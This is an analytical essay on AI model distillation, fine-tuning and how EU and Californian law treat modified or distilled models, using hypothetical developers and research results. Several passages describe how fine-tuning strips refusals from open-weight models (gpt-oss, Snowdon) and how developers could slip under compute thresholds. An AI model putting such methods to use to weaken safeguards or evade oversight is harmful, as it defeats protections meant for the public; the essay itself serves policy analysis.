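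A narrower attempt worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers like those in one test. After training on these alone, the imitator improved sharply on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The team reasoned that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the imitators' base models had, and that a comparatively tiny set of answers could transfer only the knowledge it covered. Matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, or a better base model.

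DeepSeek had a better base model, nearly 30 times as much text, written-out reasoning and a filter for correct answers. It changed all of these together, so its students' success does not show which mattered most. Their success does fit the 2023 explanation fairly well. The students did best on competition maths, the subject with the most samples. The base model already had considerable untapped ability, since reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score to 47 per cent.

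C's dataset is over 100 times the size of the largest one in the 2023 study. It is large enough to cover several fields in depth, but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens from which a model like S learns its general knowledge.

### When a stronger teacher is a worse one

Busbridge and colleagues set out to predict how good a student will be before anyone trains it. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted ordinary text. A simplified form of their law is:

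L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's, and a lower loss is better. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. A larger student or more text makes the bracketed term smaller. The factor g represents how hard it is for the student to mimic this teacher, and it grows as the teacher gets further ahead of what the student could have learned on its own.

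When the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises. The student benefits at first, but past a certain point the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The law also predicts that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough data and computation. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer who wants one good model and has no teacher should train the model directly. C is in the best position the study considers, because S already exists and C pays for none of its training. C's budget is also small. But the Apple team trained students from scratch on full probabilities, so their thresholds do not apply directly to a developer who fine-tunes a finished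 model on written answers.

The capacity gap does seem to occur with written answers. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which compared ways of building reasoning datasets, found that student models learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 1.9 per cent in code and 2.6 per cent in maths, although R1 was the stronger model overall.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports the same pattern across many pairs of models. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. R1 was a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a small teacher helped a 14-billion-parameter student little. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) concludes, however, that the effect is not universal in practice. Stronger teachers also supply more usable training data,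 which can outweigh the effect. The paper recommends the stronger teacher when the difference in performance is large and distillation has already proved better than no distillation.

C therefore cannot assume that the best model will produce the best student. A teacher that is easier to get might serve almost as well, and R is an obvious candidate because anyone can download it and run it privately. If the consortium cut off C's access to S, C could switch to R, and R's answers would not appear in the consortium's records.

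### Going past the teacher

In its review of earlier research, *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a student model cannot outperform its teacher. This is a sensible default assumption, since a student that only copies has no obvious way to improve on its teacher, but some of the Apple students predicted text better than their teachers did.

A student model can also surpass its teacher if it learns from its own attempts as well as the teacher's solutions. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a student learned to repair software from a stronger model's solutions and then through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Of 688 tasks, it solved 20 that neither its teacher nor its own earlier version had solved. With a weaker teacher, which solved 192 tasks, the student solved 208, but it had already solved 195 before training. Both results depend on reinforcement learning on tasks that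 a computer can check, which C's run does not include.

*SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reaches a similar result without training the student. The method turns records of GPT-4o's work into a library of written procedures that other models can use. With this library, Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, while GPT-4o completed 96.3 per cent. These tasks are simple and GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about S's hardest abilities. But a developer who did the same with S would use no training computation, so no compute test would detect it. The result also wouldn't count as a derived model, because the developer wouldn't have altered any weights or trained on any outputs.

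### Long tasks

Many of the abilities that worry governments involve long sequences of actions, such as breaking into a network or running experiments. A model that works this way, using tools and reacting to the results, is called an agent. Copying a teacher model works less well for training agents, for a reason that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* takes from older research on imitation. The teacher's runs include only situations that the teacher gets into, so when the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it lands in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

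If the student errs at a rate ε per step, its total error over n steps can grow as fast as ε × n², so a task ten times as long can produce up to a hundred times as much error. Developers can avoid this worst case by having the teacher correct the student in situations the student has reached by itself.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* applies this argument to competition between AI companies. It argues that a model trained with reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own errors, and that imitation transfers the teacher's answers but not this skill. A distilled model could therefore nearly match its teacher on benchmarks and still fail at long tasks. The argument is plausible, but the experiments support only part of it.

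The clearest support comes from *SWE-OPD* (2026), in which a coding model with 9 billion parameters got worse after training on a stronger teacher model's complete runs, but improved when the teacher instead supervised the smaller model's own steps. The first method was at a disadvantage because its training data included runs in which the teacher failed or reached a length limit. A careful developer would remove those runs.

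Other students did learn from complete runs. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, which is the same size as C's student, on 15,300 recorded command-line runs. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose sevenfold to 24.3 per cent, though it still failed about three in four tasks. The strongest teacher again did not produce the best students. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among the teachers, but its students were significantly weaker than DeepSeek-V3.2's.

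Some ability to recover from errors can also transfer. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares students trained on runs of different lengths. On 36 tasks, successes in which the student ran into an error and fixed it rose from 27 with the shortest runs to 42 with the longest. Successes in which it avoided the problem also rose, from 42 to 54, so the students became better in general and only slightly more inclined to recover.

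Agent training can take very little compute. *SWE-Next* (2026) used eight A100 chips, an older type than the H100, to train on 3,700 runs from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. For a model the size of C's, four passes through that many runs at their maximum length would take less than 10^20 FLOP, about 1 per cent of C's run. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that a few good examples can bring out an agent's skills if the base model can already work with code and tools, so the starting model again matters as much as the teacher.

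C could also have S correct its student's mistakes. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes a student working on a task while the teacher writes the next action from the point the student has reached. Many versions of this need the teacher's probabilities. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids that by letting the student consult a stronger model in plain text during a task. The student then learns from its own attempts as well as from rewards. The full method scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 for imitating the stronger model's replies and 47.5 for rewards without distillation. On outside tests, with no adviser to consult, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 30.3, close to the 30.6 of a 35-billion-parameter model. So paid access to S is enough for C to use a better method than copying, but C would have to build practice tasks and query S throughout training.

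### What C's student would inherit

C's student would probably inherit most of S's skill at problems with short, checkable answers, provided the problems are not far beyond what its base model can learn. DeepSeek achieved this for maths and programming with a quarter of the text. The student would probably inherit a smaller share of S's ability on the hardest problems. In *The Distillation Game*, students trained on written reasoning scored only 1 to 5 points higher on the harder maths test than students trained on questions and answers.

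The rest depends largely on what C asks. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) finds that harder questions draw out more reasoning steps and usually make better training examples. If C spreads 2 million questions over every subject, the student will probably sound like S and know much less. If they are all about finding flaws in software, the student could become good at that while remaining mediocre at most other things. A regulator who tests C's student should therefore start with the subjects C asked about, which the consortium can look up in its logs.

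Two of S's abilities probably would not transfer. One is its broad factual knowledge, which C could copy only piece by piece. The other is reliable work over long tasks, which may be most of what S has to offer. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares 16 open models, none larger than C's, with GPT-5. The strongest open model matched GPT-5 overall, and GPT-5's advantage was clearest in long-term planning. C's base model may therefore already handle routine tool use but lack the long-term planning that is hardest to copy.

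C could try to add that part with reinforcement learning. This stage would not need approval under Scher and colleagues' agreement if inspectors counted it as a separate run of less than 10^22 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest adjusting the compute test for what a student inherits. Regulators would assume that reusing another model, including by distillation, cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. Multiplying the compute for C's run by ten gives 9.2×10^22 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, C would then need approval but would stay just below the ban on post-training at 10^23 FLOP. That seems reasonable, because somebody ought to test the model.

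The factor of ten is rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings. It also does not vary with the purpose of the model being trained. A hospital that used S's answers to train a model for summarising discharge letters would get the same multiplier as a developer who had asked S 2 million questions about breaking into computers.

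## gpt-oss and Thomson: what fine-tuning adds to released weights

A and B don't need to copy a teacher, because R's weights already contain all of R's abilities. For them, the important difference is between the finished model and R. Fine-tuning can adapt a model's existing ability to a task, weaken its safeguards or add new general ability, and a single run can do all three.

### What fine-tuning changes

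Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way as its first training run. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the two differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. So no technical feature of a run marks where adaptation ends and frontier development begins.

A wants to adapt R, which already has a good deal of medical knowledge. Training on the hospital records adds the local abbreviations and the format of a discharge letter. Such training often leaves the underlying abilities unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. An ability that seems lost can return quickly with a little more training.

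The same finding helps explain why safeguards are fragile. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, which hides the ability to answer without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that people who hold the weights can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.)

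Only new general ability looks like frontier development, since a developer who improves R's general reasoning is doing the same work as the consortium. But weakening R's safeguards may matter more for safety, because it takes very little training and gives users access to whatever R could already do.

One way to tell new ability from adaptation is to give the model many attempts at each problem. Suppose R solves 30 of 100 problems on the first attempt and 60 within 16 attempts. If fine-tuning raises the first-attempt score to 50 but the 16-attempt score stays at 60, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve. If the 16-attempt score rises to 75, the model can now solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

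*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports roughly the same two patterns in small models trained on puzzles. Training on the answers alone improved first-attempt scores at every model size, but raised 16-attempt scores less in larger models. Training on worked reasoning raised 16-attempt scores more than training on answers alone, especially on harder puzzles.

### The gpt-oss study

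OpenAI faced the consortium's problem in 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how dangerous someone could make the model. They fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

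OpenAI compared the results with those of three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of its closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Fine-tuning reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. One test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the human expert baseline of 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to lost refusals and partly to greater ability. Because the release version's zero reflects refusals, we cannot tell from these scores how much each contributed to the increase on this test.

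Even so, the fine-tuned copy scored higher than o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

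The cybersecurity tests measure added ability more cleanly, because gpt-oss never refused in them, so fine-tuning could not raise its score by removing refusals. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches. They were not surprised that further specialised training achieved little, because the model had already had extensive training in general agent skills.

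OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The consortium could copy this approach, but it would also have to test for self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because part of its purpose would be to control the automation of AI research. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the High level and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

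Comparing a model with what is already available can also miss gradual increases in danger, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could make open models dangerous without any one of them looking like a big step. The comparison probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, since nobody had fine-tuned the rival open models in the same way.

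The study's reassuring result may not apply to R. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, which was below the danger level. R would be a far stronger model, so removing its refusals would make more capability available for misuse.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, the consortium could instead keep the dangerous material out of R's training data. OpenAI tried a mild form of this in gpt-oss's first training run by filtering out some hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. This made no visible difference, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained on the full amount.

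O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, using the same design but different training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3×10^22 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A more selective version, which used a small language model to check the flagged documents, added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

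The questions used to measure the effect covered biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their general scores did not drop.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on them, but it quickly wore away circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after the first run that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics. That difference matters for A, which does not want to remove safeguards but could do so by accident.

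O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that somebody able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect getting good data to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and the dataset covers only fairly harmless topics.

The attack used about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of the model's original training compute. The same fraction of R's training compute would be 1.7×10^23 FLOP, over 150 times A's run but less than 1/700 of B's. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether resistance to such attacks grows in proportion to the original training compute. Still, it seems safe to assume that filtering could not stop B from teaching R almost anything B had the data for.

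A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking skill would probably be hard to filter out too, because so much of it is ordinary programming. All the evidence comes from small, fairly weak models answering multiple-choice questions.

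For a consortium that wants to publish weights, filtering is still the best option, mainly because it protects against people with small budgets, whom R would help most. The consortium cannot remove knowledge from R after training it with 3×10^26 FLOP, so it would have to know from the start that it would publish R. S could keep the knowledge filtered out of R, since the consortium controls who uses S. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for closed models, in which only trusted users can access sensitive databases.

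This filtering might have a drawback for A. O'Brien and colleagues checked that the filtered models still knew school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that check because those subjects overlap so much with the filtered material. A hospital's infectious-disease department might find that R knows surprisingly little about infectious disease.

### Thomson

The gpt-oss study concerned an imagined attacker, while *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes what a legitimate outside developer achieved with somebody else's weights and a fairly large budget. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, built the Thomson models with Imperial College London and released its report on them in August 2026. The stated aim is "SovereignAI", which here means any organisation's ability to build, run and govern its own AI, though people often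 use the term for national independence in AI.

The company started from two open Qwen models made by Alibaba and changed the larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, in three stages. The first stage adjusted the model's values so that its answers on contested political topics followed a publicly written constitution. The result of that stage alone is a separate model called Snowdon. The second stage added knowledge through continued pre-training, which is more of the kind of training a model gets in its first run. It used 200 billion tokens, roughly a third from the company's own documents, a third from synthetic text based on them, and a third from general text to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. The third stage trained the model's behaviour, mostly through reinforcement learning on legal work and long research tasks.

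Chen and colleagues put the total at 4.6×10^23 FLOP, which would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 for post-training. Continued pre-training accounted for 54 per cent of the total and reinforcement learning for 44 per cent. Other models used about an eighth of the reinforcement learning compute to grade Thomson's attempts.

That total may be much too high. Chen and colleagues calculated it from the hardware and assumed that the chips ran at 85 per cent of their peak speed during continued pre-training, which would be remarkable. The model uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the rule of thumb one pass through the data took

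6 × 1.7×10^10 active parameters × 2×10^11 tokens ≈ 2.0×10^22 FLOP

The reported figure for this stage is 2.5×10^23, about twelve times as much. If the figures for the later stages are overstated by a similar factor, Thomson was under the limit.

The table shows selected scores, in per cent, for the original model, Snowdon and the finished Thomson.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon (values only) | Thomson |
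|---|---|---|---|
| Added training, in FLOP | none | 5.1×10^20 | 4.6×10^23 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Long legal tasks (Harvey benchmark) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Working with long texts | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

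Chen and colleagues read these results as a broad improvement, worth up to seven months of progress at the leading companies. Thomson's average was higher than GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 5's, and a point below Claude Opus 4.8's. But the average is weighted heavily towards law, and the gains outside the company's own fields came mostly from one category, long texts. The mean of the nine general categories rose by 3.2 points, but by less than one when long texts are excluded. Snowdon, which had been taught no new knowledge, already showed nearly all of the improvement on long texts, so the original model may have failed those tests because of how it behaved rather than because it was unable to handle the texts.

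Most of Thomson's gains therefore look like adaptation. The best candidate for new ability is the 15-point rise on long legal tasks, which require a model to work through many documents and produce a finished piece of work. Models distilled from a stronger one struggle to learn that sort of skill. However, the skill is limited to one profession, and the fine-tuned model got worse at coding.

Snowdon's last score is relevant to regulating developers like A. Changing the model's values took only 5×10^20 FLOP, half of A's budget, and lowered its score on adversarial safety tests from 95.9 to 78.8, even though the developers had tried to preserve its safe behaviour. On a simpler measure, how often it refused unsafe requests, the drop was only 0.8 points. Later stages restored most of the adversarial score, but a developer with A's budget would not have reached those stages.

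The final training run cost less than $450,000. At that price per FLOP, A's run would cost about $1,000 and B's nearly $120 million. The final run was a small part of the whole project's cost, which Chen and colleagues estimate at around $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. Much of that money went to work the company can use again.

### How much ability later training can add

The usual way to express such gains is to ask how much more first-run training would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain:

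gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is the computation a model without the improvement would need to reach the improved model's score. A review of published results for more than a dozen techniques found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, while the fine-tuning typically took under 1 per cent of the computation used in the original run. For example, teaching a model to use a web browser improved its score on a set of factual questions by as much as a more than 13-fold increase in training computation would have, and took about 0.01 per cent of the original computation.

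Each gain applies to a single benchmark, and the same fine-tuning can produce no gain on another. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. If A's fine-tuning had a gain of 5 on discharge letters, R would write them like a model trained with 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That is more than Forethought's treaty would let anyone use without approval, but it would be absurd to treat the hospital as though it had trained such a model.

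Estimates for general ability are much lower. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do, and that it improves performance by only about 2 per cent once it uses 14.4 per cent as much computation as the original training. They therefore suggest counting fine-tuning computation only once it reaches 15 per cent. They wrote in early 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning was still new.

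Reinforcement learning has since expanded what post-training can add to a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from early reasoning training at about a factor of 10 on tests of science and maths. A month later Epoch AI reported, in a piece listed on its *AI software progress* page, that GPT-5 had used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A gain that large across several subjects is closer to general ability than anything in the instruction-following example, although the test problems all have definite answers.

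The clearest case of an outsider doing this at scale is Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, on code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. By that measure, it was learning to solve new problems, though some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose its good solutions more often.

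Cursor then trained a successor from the same Kimi checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85 per cent of the computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent is what Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, used to train the original, Cursor used nearly six times as much computation as Moonshot did. The score on one public test of software repair rose from 73.7 to 79.8 per cent. After that much further training, it is hard to say whose model it is, and calling it a fine-tuned Kimi is true but not very informative.

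What a model learned before reinforcement learning still affected the result. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three copies of a Qwen model different amounts of continued pre-training, then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned more about code beforehand ended up better.

### Where A and B fall

A's run is adaptation. It uses 1/300,000 of the computation that went into R's original training, on a narrow kind of text, and no evidence suggests that this could produce new general ability. It could weaken R's safeguards, as happened with Snowdon, so it would be sensible to ask A to repeat the safety tests after training. Someone trying to remove the safeguards might need no more computation than A, and a compute test could not tell the two apart.

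B wants new general ability and has enough computation to pursue it. Its run uses 40 per cent as much computation as R's training did, and about 260 times Thomson's reported total. How much B gains depends on the kind of training it does. More ordinary training would produce a model with 1.4 times R's computation behind it, a modest increase compared with the factors of 5 and 10 above. Reinforcement learning might improve the model much more if the consortium had given R little of it. If R had already had a lot, B would probably find, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, that the easy gains had already been made.

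The consortium therefore has some influence over what outsiders can add. Publishing R after heavy reinforcement learning would leave B less room to improve it cheaply, but would also give everyone who downloads it a more capable model.

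## How existing law classes a modified or distilled model

No law yet reserves advanced AI for a consortium, but lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it. Their laws mostly require developers to test, document and report, so an overly broad rule would mean some extra paperwork for a hospital that modifies a model. The same rule in a consortium's treaty could end the hospital's project.

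### Europe's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the Commission would usually regard the coordinator as the provider, or sometimes the consortium itself, so one of these would probably be responsible for R.

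The Act imposes heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model over this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. R exceeds the threshold by a factor of 30. An open licence would not exempt R from these duties, because the exemptions for open models do not extend to systemic-risk models.

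In the EU, a model's capabilities can override the presumption based on training compute. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP may try to prove that it falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act counts the cumulative computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data in that total. Under the guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights also includes the computation that produced them. A's total is therefore 3×10^26 FLOP plus a negligible 10^21. By that measure alone, the hospital project would be responsible for a systemic-risk model.

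### The one-third rule

The Commission avoids this result by asking first whether A is a provider at all. An outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks for a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. For R, a third is 10^26 FLOP, and the two developers who start from R compare with it as follows:

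- A: 10^21 ÷ (3×10^26) ≈ 0.0003 per cent of R's training;
- B: 1.2×10^26 ÷ (3×10^26) = 40 per cent.

A does not become a provider, but B does. Someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification. But B modified a systemic-risk model, so the Commission presumes that the new model also poses a systemic risk, and B takes on the full set of duties.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so B could report 9.5×10^25 FLOP and fall below the threshold. B would have to believe that estimate, because the guidelines call for the provider's best judgement and a record of the method. B could also accept that it is a provider and argue that its model is well behind S, and so not among the most advanced. It could not rely on safeguards it had added, because the Commission does not accept those as grounds for an exemption.

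The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same new data takes proportionally more computation, so a fixed limit would treat two otherwise identical projects differently. But a relative limit also lets outsiders use more computation on a larger model before the systemic-risk duties apply. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1×10^25 FLOP has all of these duties, while one that adds 9×10^25 FLOP to R has none, even though the second company used about eight times as much computation and started from a much stronger model.

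For changes below a third, the Commission seems to assume that the original provider can foresee the effect on systemic risk. That assumption is demanding, given that about 5×10^20 FLOP was enough to weaken the safeguards of the model that became Snowdon. The guidelines also have no rule for adding up modifications by different companies. If four companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the computation behind the previous company's model, the last model would have nearly three times R's computation behind it, but none of the four would have passed the one-third threshold.

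If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3×10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (3.3×10^22) for any other. Chen and colleagues reported a total of 4.6×10^23 FLOP for Thomson, which lies between the two, so whether it exceeds the fallback limit depends on whether the underlying Qwen model is a systemic-risk model. For R, the fallback is 30 times stricter than the normal rule. The consortium could therefore impose the stricter limit on everyone who trains R further if it disclosed too little about R's training for anyone to estimate the compute. A would still be under the limit by a factor of 3,300, and B would exceed the limit under either rule.

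None of this applies to the original provider. If the consortium continued R's training itself, the Commission would still regard the result as the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control of the weights is an important consideration. The consortium could therefore benefit from fine-tuning S for hospitals on its own machines, since it would probably remain the provider and nobody else would hold the weights.

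Before the one-third rule, the Commission proposed a different bar for modifiers. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a law firm's summary of the draft from April 2025, gives that bar as around 3×10^21 FLOP, a third of a fixed threshold. C's run of 9.2×10^21 FLOP would have crossed it and A's would not. As with the treaties, though, the bar separates the two only because their runs happen to differ in size.

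The 10^25 figure may also change. The journalist Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms. The Commission can change it without a new vote on the whole Act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April, although tens of models were about to pass the limit.

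Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mostly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI. None of the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the one-third rule. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### Students under the European rules

Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out in early 2025 that the AI Act did not address distillation. The Commission's guidelines did so a few months later, largely in favour of the student model's developer. The developer need not count the computation used to train the teacher, but must count the computation the teacher used to generate training data, including discarded answers, unless the data is public. The Commission excludes public data because it may be indistinguishable from other web data.

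For C, writing the answers could easily take more computation than training on them. If S uses a trillion parameters for each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, its answers took

2 × 10^12 parameters × 1.6×10^10 tokens = 3.2×10^22 FLOP

That is three and a half times the compute of C's own run. Adding both to the 6.9×10^24 FLOP used for C's open model gives about 7.0×10^24 FLOP, or 70 per cent of the systemic-risk limit. S would need nearly 100 trillion active parameters to push C over the limit. C could also leave out the 3.2×10^22 FLOP if it published its dataset.

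C is even further from becoming a provider. For an ordinary model, the one-third rule counts only computation that directly adjusts the weights, so the comparison is

9.2×10^21 ÷ (6.9×10^24) ≈ 0.13 per cent

C would have to do 250 times as much training to reach a third. No one else is an obvious candidate for responsibility, because the company that made the open model knows nothing about C, and the consortium made neither the original model nor the student.

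The Commission could still act against C, because the one-third threshold is only an indication of the real criterion, a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DeepSeek's students changed a great deal on training runs much smaller than C's. With good test results, the Commission might persuade a court that C's student had too, but the guidelines do not bind the courts, and C could reply that it had relied on the Commission's own figure. The Commission could also act only if C had put the student on the market, which includes using it internally for work essential to a customer service but not keeping it for research.

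A company that distils its own model is probably in a different position. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, so it defines a model broadly, to include everything a provider develops after its first large training run. On that reading, a small version of S made by the consortium would carry the same duties as S, while C's very similar model carries none.

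### California's two bills

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote its definitions, which dealt with modified models in more detail than any of the laws that followed. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created another covered model. A "covered model derivative" was a copy that had undergone less fine-tuning than that, was unmodified, had been altered in other ways or had been combined with other software.

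The bill sorts the first two developers sensibly. A's model is a derivative of R, while B's is a covered model in its own right, since B used four times the computation required and would spend nearly $120 million at Thomson's price per FLOP. For R, the threshold is a tenth of the computation used in the original training, so the bill was stricter than the EU's rule and would have become stricter still as models grew.

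C's student was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the wording on copies altered in other ways could have included distillation, but that reading seems too broad, because the definition required a copy of a covered model and C never has a copy of S.

The bill's fine-tuning clause also did not apply when the starting model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer could take a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 9×10^25, and the clause would not cover the result, even though the total was 1.8×10^26.

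An earlier draft, from May 2024, might have reached C. It extended the definition to models trained with enough computing power that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped this version. Developers need less computation every year to match a 2024 model, so the definition would eventually have covered very ordinary models. In his veto message, Newsom still asked whether a law should be based on cost and computation at all or on a system's actual risks.

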